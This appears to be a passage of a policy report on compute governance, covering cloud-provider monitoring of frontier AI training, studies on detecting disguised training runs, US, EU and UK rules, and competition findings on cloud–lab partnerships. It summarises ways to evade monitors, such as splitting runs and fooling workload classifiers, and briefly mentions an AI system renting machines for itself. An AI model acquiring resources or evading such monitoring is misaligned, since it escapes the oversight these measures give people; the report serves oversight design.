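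| Code, training data and test results | No, unless the customer shares them | What the model is learning, and whether the lab ran a safety test | Not sharing them |

A provider could tell that 10,000 chips had spent 90 days on what looked like one job, but not whether the training data included the genomes of dangerous viruses or whether the lab had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. Confidential computing might eventually let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else.

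Enforcement is also limited if a provider can't see a customer's code. The provider can close the customer's account whenever it likes, but it can't block one particular model while leaving the customer's other work alone.

### Know-your-customer checks

A year earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had described how the identity checks might work in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The checks would apply to customers whose compute passed a threshold, which could initially be set at about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. It would also ask what the compute was for, and report customers who matched a government's "high-risk" profile.

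Because a customer's total compute use builds up over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access. Being able to cut off access makes rented compute easier to control than exported chips, which a government can't take back.

Such a scheme might run into the same problems as bank reporting rules. US banks largely failed to comply with their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers responded by splitting large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Compliance is also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022.

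A scheme for compute should cost far less because it would cover so few customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and a customer spending that much normally has to negotiate with a sales team anyway.

Identity checks are most useful against customers who hide who they are, such as a sanctioned company behind a shell firm. Egan and Heim also mention an AI system that tries to rent more machines for itself. But the checks would reveal almost nothing about the main partnerships, because Amazon, for example, already knows that its customer is Anthropic. To oversee the leading labs, a regulator would need to know about their experiments.

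### Counting operations

Compute accounting gives the size of a job. The basic formula is

C = N × P × U × T,

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, P each chip's peak speed in operations per second, U the utilization (the share of that speed the job actually achieves) and T the time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

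10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A provider with only its billing records doesn't know U, but it can set U to 1 to get an upper limit of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That would rule out a single run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the US government chose in 2023. The rules also have to specify what counts as an operation, since many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

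A lab's declared model size and training data give the provider an independent check on the amount of computation implied by the lab's chip-hours. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) notes that training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, very close to the published figure of 3.1 × 10²³. If the declared size and data implied far fewer operations than the chip-hours did, the provider would have reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

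Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. This looks too high, because at 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that many H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough. OpenAI's Abilene site, with chips equivalent to about a million H100s, could reach the threshold in three days at 40% utilization.

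#### Splitting a run between providers

A lab can save a partly trained model, move it to another cloud and carry on. Suppose it does this twice:

| Stage | Operations at this provider | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold | Model's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 6 × 10²⁵ | 60% | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Provider B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Provider C | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The finished model exceeds the threshold by 20%, but no single provider recorded a crossing. Under Egan and Heim's warning levels, provider A would get the 50% warning and the other two would get no warning.

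Seferis and Fist argue that authorities could probably catch this if providers pooled their records. Each provider would report large training jobs to a central body, identifying customers by code instead of name, and that body would add up the jobs. A provider that tracks uploads might also notice a very large file arriving just before training began. If providers reported every job of at least 10²⁵ operations, all three stages would show up, and a lab would have to split the same run into more than 12 smaller pieces to hide it.

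Their argument rests on assumptions they did not test in a working system. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them take part, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. A developer willing to wait three years or more might escape, but they expect its model to be out of date by then.

Heim and colleagues are more optimistic that the threshold would discourage splitting. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a lab would have to divide the next generation's training between more than ten providers to stay under it. This would discourage splitting a run of 10²⁷ operations, but not one only slightly over the limit, like the one in the table.

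A lab could also run the pieces at the same time. This used to be impractical because machines at different sites could not exchange gradients quickly enough. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication by a factor of about 500, though only across four small sites and with models of at most about a billion parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that such methods increase the risk of structuring. A lab may also split its work without trying to hide anything. Anthropic already rents from four large providers, so it could cross a threshold this way.

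#### Models below the threshold

A bigger problem is that training a leading model may take fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. A 10²⁶ rule would have missed them even if perfectly enforced. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so outsiders had been misjudging which models exceeded the threshold, an error that providers' records could have corrected.

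Egan and Heim expected better algorithms to make a lower threshold necessary and recommended regular reviews. They also noted that developing a system can take two to four times as much compute as training it, because of the experiments involved. A model whose final training run used 5 × 10²⁵ operations might therefore have taken 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ in total to develop. A rule based on a customer's total compute would cover the lab that developed the model, but it would also cover any company that used enough compute to answer users' questions. It would therefore be a good way to identify large AI companies, but not their riskiest experiments.

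### Recognizing a training run

To count only training, a provider has to distinguish it from other work, which is the purpose of workload classification. Heim and colleagues describe a process that combines measurements with statements from the customer:

1. The provider lists which of its clusters are big enough for frontier training.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on them and records their patterns of power use, chip activity and network traffic.
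3. It uses these records to set simple limits or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
4. It asks customers on those clusters what they are running, compares the answers with the classifier's results and follows up when the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the outside world. Earlier classifiers had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy in a set of more than 3,000 jobs. But the people running those jobs weren't trying to disguise them, and Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator.

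In 2026, researchers tested several methods of identifying computing workloads against deliberate attempts to disguise them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings such as power, temperature and memory use from counters built into Nvidia GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables, where the GPU's software could not alter the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for an entire data center.

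| Test | Ordinary training | Hardest disguises | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | Nine types of GPU, up to eight at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One GPU |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected | As few as 27% of five-minute recordings detected, but at least 87% of runs over a day | Simulation only |

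**Built-in counters.** Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to recognize them. In their hardest test, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%, otherwise switching to other work. Such disguises fooled the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. The figures in the table come from a classifier retrained on other attacks of this kind.

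Disguised jobs spread across several GPUs were detected at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips. False alarms are a bigger concern. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the short recordings that contained no training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a provider with 1,000 legitimate jobs would wrongly flag about 31 of them.

The method also assumes that the customer can't falsify the counters, which is reasonable when the customer rents a virtual machine. But a lab that rents bare-metal servers manages the software on them itself, so the provider would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust the readings.

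In Gargiulo and Kulp's power cable recordings, training stood out most clearly when the GPU updated the model's parameters, which caused a short, deep dip in power. Training was hardest to detect when it updated only a small add-on to the model and the updates were hidden among long stretches of answering prompts. An extra detection rule based on the dip caught nearly all of these cases. Disguising the training also reduced its speed by 28% to 69%.

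Machines in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter for the whole building could detect this rhythm with two readings a second. An operator could hide the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work in each step, but in small experiments this took 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. This method can't distinguish training from other work with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tried it on a real data center.

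Kimpson later tested a version of the comparison between declared and actual work in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). He recorded the electrical pattern of permitted work on one GPU and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 periods of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it failed if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the reference recording. About 90 seconds of such training, in a reference sample of less than half an hour, was enough to make one kind of hidden training undetectable, and no alarm revealed the problem.

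These results suggest that hiding a large training run is possible but expensive, which should deter a lab that is racing its competitors. They are less helpful for supervising the main partnerships, where everyone knows the labs are training models and the question is what those models are learning.

The line between training and use is also blurring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as models gain more ability from the computing they do while answering. A classifier that counted only model updates would have missed most of the Dota 2 experiment, in which most of the machines were playing games or choosing actions.

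### What the law requires

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the US government's first serious attempt to use compute providers to monitor frontier training. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report the location of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a fast enough network. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

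The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that combined this requirement with an earlier order from the last days of Trump's first term. BIS, the department's export-control agency, explained that US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal covered anyone who opened or maintained an account, so it went well beyond AI labs (Justia, 2024).

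The U.S. Commerce Department's proposal would have required a cloud provider to report a transaction if the provider knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the transaction could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. Deliberately avoiding the facts would have counted as knowledge, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. But the proposal did not require providers to monitor American labs. Heim and colleagues also found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

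California came closer to covering American labs. Its bill SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement for developers. The proposed identity checks could have survived because they were partly based on an earlier Trump order, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025. In June 2026, the national security think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that providers had "no binding obligation to verify their customers" or to share customer information with the government. It thought providers probably collected some information about large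 customers anyway.

Congress has been debating a bill known as RASA, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use remotely. If the Commerce Department then issued rules, providers would have to verify that their customers were allowed to use the chips, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also presents the argument that leaving access open preserves American companies' market share and helps the government see what Chinese companies are doing. The second benefit is limited if, as CNAS argues, the government can't see what happens on commercial clouds. RASA aims to keep chips from foreign rivals, and it would not require Microsoft or Amazon to check the safety of an American lab's experiments.

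The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, does not appear to commit cloud providers to monitoring their customers' training runs. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Google and SpaceX rent machines to Anthropic, but the reported commitments cover only each company's own controls. The cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not among the six. An auditor could ask a lab for its provider's usage records to check the lab's account, but no reported term requires this.

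In the European Union, the AI Act puts the main duties on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The 10,000-chip run above would exceed this threshold, as would each of the three stages of the split run on its own, but the act does not require the cloud provider to report the run.

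European data-center operators must report the energy performance of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, including how much power each site uses and how much data it handles. Officials can therefore learn a data center's electricity use without learning who trained a model there. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, treats checking a declared amount of compute and checking that no run goes undeclared as separate problems. Cloud providers' records could help with both.

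### Privacy, relocation and conflicts of interest

Usage records can be sensitive even if they contain no code or data. A provider might learn from them that a competitor had started a huge training run, and roughly when it would finish. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed records to themselves and alert the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect a lab's secrets from officials, but not from a provider that makes its own models. Such a provider would also need a barrier between its monitoring staff and its model developers.

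Foreign customers also have reason to worry about the US government, which used surveillance law in 2022 to make Microsoft hand over data from more than 42,000 accounts. American customers have some constitutional protection, since a company that searches their files on the government's behalf may count as a government agent. Billing records and similar usage data probably have less protection than encrypted files, which is another reason to base monitoring on chip-hours and power use.

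Competition law may also restrict which records rival providers can share with one another. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

Strict rules in one country might send training elsewhere. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time. Most belonged to US companies, so American rules could at first apply well beyond US borders. But customers who cared about privacy might gradually move to other providers.

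The largest labs would find it hard to relocate to avoid oversight. Anthropic has minimum commitments to its three main cloud providers that run into the 2030s, and a new site on the scale of Abilene needs land, power and hundreds of thousands of chips. Smaller developers could move more easily. Heim and colleagues suggest giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt similar rules, though they acknowledge that this could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies lead in chips.

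Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". If a report halted Anthropic's training, for example, Amazon could lose far more on its Anthropic holdings than in rental income. A provider may also be in more of a hurry than the lab, as Microsoft showed when it tested GPT-4 in India before the joint Deployment Safety Board had approved the model.

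A provider that competes with its customer could also be too strict. Google might benefit if a false alarm delayed Claude, and Anthropic would have trouble proving that the mistake was deliberate. Regulators would therefore need to check the provider's work as well as the lab's. Heim and colleagues propose inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licenses for providers. A power meter controlled by the regulator would help too, especially where a lab runs its own data center and the regulator has no separate provider to ask.

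### Oversight by invitation

A lab can also choose to share internal data with outsiders, who can then learn things that a cloud provider could not work out from usage records. Anthropic gave such data to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

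If AI helps a lab find better algorithms, the lab's models can improve quickly while its compute use barely changes. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, so a monitor that tracks only chip-hours may miss much of what makes a new model dangerous.

METR also criticized Anthropic, which had given it access, concluding that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

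But Anthropic controlled what the public could read, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR for much of the assessment. Anthropic could also decline to invite METR back, and a lab with more to hide might never invite an outside reviewer.

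A cloud provider could stop an experiment, which METR could not have done whatever it found, but the provider would rarely have evidence as good as METR's. A government could combine that power with better evidence by requiring an independent assessment, by an assessor the lab could not dismiss, before a provider supplies compute for the largest runs. Neither the reported terms of the White House accord nor the labs' published cloud contracts include such a requirement.

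## What competition authorities found about the partnerships

Competition authorities can make companies hand over contracts and internal documents, so they have seen more of the partnerships' private terms than most outsiders. The FTC studied Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether it could treat the same three deals as mergers. Both agencies were looking for harm to competition, but some of their findings also matter for safety.

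### How the FTC gathered its evidence

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand answers and documents from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to all five companies, which supplied material until September. It asked for the agreements and the reasons for them, evidence of how far each partner influenced the other, and internal analyses of the effect on competition. It also asked for documents about exclusivity and privileged access, and anything the companies had given other governments.

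The FTC staff's January 2025 report has two main weaknesses. Staff anonymized much of what they found to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership a term comes from. They also collected evidence only from the five companies, not from the startups and smaller cloud providers that the deals might have hurt. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they wrote that a full analysis of the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

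### What the contracts had in common

All three partnerships involved investments and spending commitments. Some of the companies also recognized that the provider might one day buy the lab outright, though others were less keen.

The providers' rights over the labs varied more. At least one contract gave the provider advance notice of the lab's important decisions. Another term effectively barred a lab from launching a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better model for its own customers.

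Several providers could also see, and sometimes test or sell, technology that the labs normally keep secret, such as models, training methods and source code. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn to build leading models itself. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners could place engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

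The labs got technical help in return, and at least one sought training data from its provider's products. The labs also helped design the providers' chips. One provider wanted to ensure that a major lab was not training its models solely on a competitor's chips.

### The harms FTC staff thought possible

**The partnerships could leave less computing for other customers.** A provider that owns part of one lab has a reason to put that lab first. Providers complained internally in 2023 that GPUs were scarce, but those complaints do not show that any provider turned startups away to protect a partner. Exclusive deals could also keep large labs from using smaller clouds, making it harder for those clouds to grow into alternatives. FTC staff had a similar worry about skilled researchers, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all recently hired the heads of AI startups.

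A partnership can raise a lab's switching costs, the time and money it takes to move to another cloud. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. A lab may also have to pay to move its data out of a cloud. OpenAI has since added several other suppliers, so a rich lab can overcome these obstacles once its contract allows it, but a smaller lab might not.

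**Access to sensitive information.** One company's documents mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Providers also run marketplaces that offer their own models alongside those of other developers. At least one provider compared how often customers used its own models with how often they used other companies' models, and used the results in business decisions. This could disadvantage any lab that sells through the marketplace, even one with no partnership.

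#### The commissioners' views

All five commissioners voted to publish the report but disagreed about these possible harms. The chair, Lina Khan, said in the FTC announcement that such partnerships could "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and reveal sensitive information.

Commissioner Ferguson supported publishing the contract terms but thought that FTC staff had too little evidence to speculate about the future (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He told readers to skip the section on possible harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI labs to weaken a competitive threat. Commissioner Holyoak agreed with him and suggested that a future study could check whether contracts between these companies contain terms that restrict free speech (*Concurring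 and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

Ferguson's criticism is fair when applied to the predictions, because staff had not heard from the companies most likely to be harmed. The evidence for the contract terms is much stronger, since it comes from the companies' own documents. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* goes too far in concluding that the agency "found nothing", because staff had not tried to decide whether the deals were harmful.

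Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days after the report came out. That August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, still described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

### The UK's test of "material influence"

The CMA can review a deal as a merger even if nobody buys a majority of the shares. It recognizes three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to significantly affect a company's policy, which includes its strategy and its behavior in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, which gives full legal control.

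Influence can come from votes or board seats, but also from dependence on a lender or supplier. In a case about Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, the CMA said that a computing contract could be enough to give a provider influence if the lab became so dependent that the provider could affect its commercial policy. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had no such influence over Mistral, according to the law firm Weil.

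Before the CMA can examine whether a completed deal harms competition, the deal has to pass three tests:

1. One company has gained one of the three levels of control over another, or moved up a level.
2. The target's UK sales are above a threshold, which was £70 million in 2024, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
3. No more than four months have passed since the deal, or since the important facts about it came out.

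None of the three partnerships passed, each for a different reason.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the provider have material influence? | Main reason the CMA could not go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The CMA did not decide | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not gained even the lowest level of control |
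| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |

Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and to raise concerns with them. The technology industry association CCIA (2024) argued that a minority stake with no exclusivity would not let Amazon shape Anthropic's strategy. The CMA wrote in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence, as could a lab's dependence on its provider for computing. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence because the deal failed the size test anyway. Anthropic has since grown, with almost $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and would almost certainly meet a threshold of that size today.

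Google had similar consultation rights. But the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors had the same or similar rights, that Google's shares carried no votes, and that Anthropic could buy computing elsewhere. Google first obtained a version of these rights in a side letter in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry, so a provider may hold such rights for 18 months before a regulator finds out.

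### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA first asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as chief executive. By then it was too late to review the original investment. The CMA had not considered the deal worth investigating in 2019, when AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI had no products on sale in the UK. The CMA could now act only if Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had since become de facto control.

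The companies' accounts of their relationship changed during the inquiry, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but OpenAI initially denied even that. In September 2024, OpenAI made a new submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. Around that time, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the pressure it was under.

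The CMA concluded that Microsoft's control of computing let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that its conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. The published version of the CMA's decision leaves out most of the details. The evidence on OpenAI's business deals was mixed. In 2023, OpenAI discussed working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the plan fell through. OpenAI's deal with Apple went ahead, and Microsoft seemed content with it.

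The CMA judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events" when Altman returned to OpenAI. It accepted that Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's help, but gave much of the credit to OpenAI's staff and executives. It also thought Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive. That view is consistent with Larry Summers becoming a director despite an objection from Microsoft's president, but hard to reconcile with how firmly Microsoft's executives rejected other candidates.

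#### How the new contracts affected the result

In January 2025, six weeks before the CMA announced its decision, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. The CMA wrote that it reached its decision "particularly in light of" changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. OpenAI had also raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from investors other than Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. Its board had grown from four members to ten.

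The CMA did not say what it would have decided under the old terms. Since it still found "a high degree" of influence after these changes, the earlier arrangement was probably closer to the legal threshold. The companies changed one of the most important facts in the case while the CMA was still reviewing it. They may have made the change mainly because OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply.

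Rosa Curling, co-director of the digital-rights group Foxglove, blamed politics for the outcome, saying big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The British government had been urging regulators to support economic growth, but the regulator's published reasoning also relied on a real legal obstacle, which was that the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed.

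The CMA decided that it lacked jurisdiction over the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, but wrote that this was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise". Its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, made the same point in a post quoted by ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

In January 2024, the European Commission began examining whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. It decided later that year that the partnership did not amount to a takeover (Law Society of Ireland, *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*). France's competition authority began a broader inquiry into generative AI in February 2024 that covered the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

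### Do the deals help challengers or incumbents?

Supporters of the partnerships argue that new labs could not have competed without them. Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the largest technology companies' dominance. If he is right, blocking these deals could have protected Google from its strongest competitors.

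Critics say AI labs are paying established cloud providers for the chance to compete with them. Josh Mesout of Civo, a smaller cloud company, told Computer Weekly that depending on a handful of major firms could stifle innovation and lead to a monopoly. Civo would benefit from action against its larger competitors, but FTC staff found support for part of the argument in the partner companies' own files. At least one company believed that only a few developers could surpass the leading models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get the computing power to do so.

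Supporters of the partnerships have the better case on AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with Google to build the most advanced models, and Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's. Critics have a stronger case on cloud computing, because the labs' success brings Amazon, Microsoft and Google hundreds of billions of dollars in orders and large gains on their shares in the labs. But these three providers don't get all the business, since the labs have also given huge contracts to Oracle and SpaceX. The deals seem worst for new labs without a partner, which have to compete for chips against labs that have already reserved capacity years ahead.

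### What the findings mean for safety

A provider with access to a lab's training methods, engineers on the lab's teams and advance notice of its big decisions could learn far more about a dangerous experiment than from usage records. At least some providers had each kind of access, but the FTC report does not show that any one provider had all three. The documents describe providers using their access to improve products and plan data centers. FTC staff gave no example of a provider using it to question an experiment's safety.

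The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft a stronger right, which was to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Microsoft never did so. A director could have taken part in decisions about research and releases, although Microsoft's commercial interests might have made it a poor check on safety.

Competition policy can work against this kind of oversight. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said the companies would still hold regular meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security", but a partner at a meeting sees only what the lab chooses to present. Competition regulators usually welcome a reduction in a provider's influence, but it can mean that one fewer outsider knows what the lab is doing.

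The requirement to keep models equal across clouds could also stop a lab from trying a risky new model on its own service first, where it can watch users closely and withdraw the model quickly. Unless the contract made an exception, the lab would have to launch on its partner's cloud at the same time.

Neither authority was responsible for judging whether a lab's experiments were safe. The FTC did not request safety tests or reports of dangerous behavior in its orders. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The CMA wanted to know whether OpenAI made that choice independently of Microsoft, and had no reason to ask whether OpenAI spent enough on safety.

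A safety regulator could use the same power to demand documents, and unlike METR it would not need a lab's invitation. But a lab can finish a large training run in three months, so the regulator would have to work much faster than the CMA, which took 15 months to decide that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

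## Donated and public computing for researchers outside the leading labs

OpenAI ran its first experiments on heavily discounted machines from Amazon and Microsoft, but few other research groups have been famous enough to get such deals. University researchers, nonprofits and volunteers mostly use their institutions' computers and whatever donors and governments provide.

### The gap between universities and companies

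A typical academic AI project uses about four GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, found that most could get about four for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. The survey recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the sample may not be representative.

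*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tracked the computing power reported in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, after testing it on 400 papers they had labeled by hand, and multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest setup by the chip's rated speed. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four Nvidia A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Papers with industry authors tended to use more computing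 power than the rest.

These figures are probably too low. Only 39% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than they reported in the paper, and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments that were left out of the final version.

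At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI spent roughly half of its computing on research and training, the equivalent of some 870,000 H100s. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported that the University of Texas at Austin, one of the best-equipped universities, announced in 2024 that it would buy 600 H100s, so OpenAI's research capacity was about 1,450 times as large.

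The share of the world's AI supercomputer performance owned by universities and governments fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025, while the share owned by companies rose from under 40% to about 80%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from universities.

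It is less clear how much this gap holds back research. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that they were more likely to name talent than computing as a limit on their choice of projects. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

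But researchers choose questions they can answer with the machines they have, so both studies could have missed experiments that university researchers never proposed. CSET also found that the heaviest users of computing worried most about not having enough of it. More GPUs would probably do little for the average paper, but they are essential for research on how large models learn.

### Five ways to get large-scale computing

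Google lends its TPUs to researchers through the TPU Research Cloud. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, gave computing to EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who publish open models. The US government runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines public computers with corporate donations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. Researchers in Switzerland trained Apertus, an open model, on the public supercomputer Alps.

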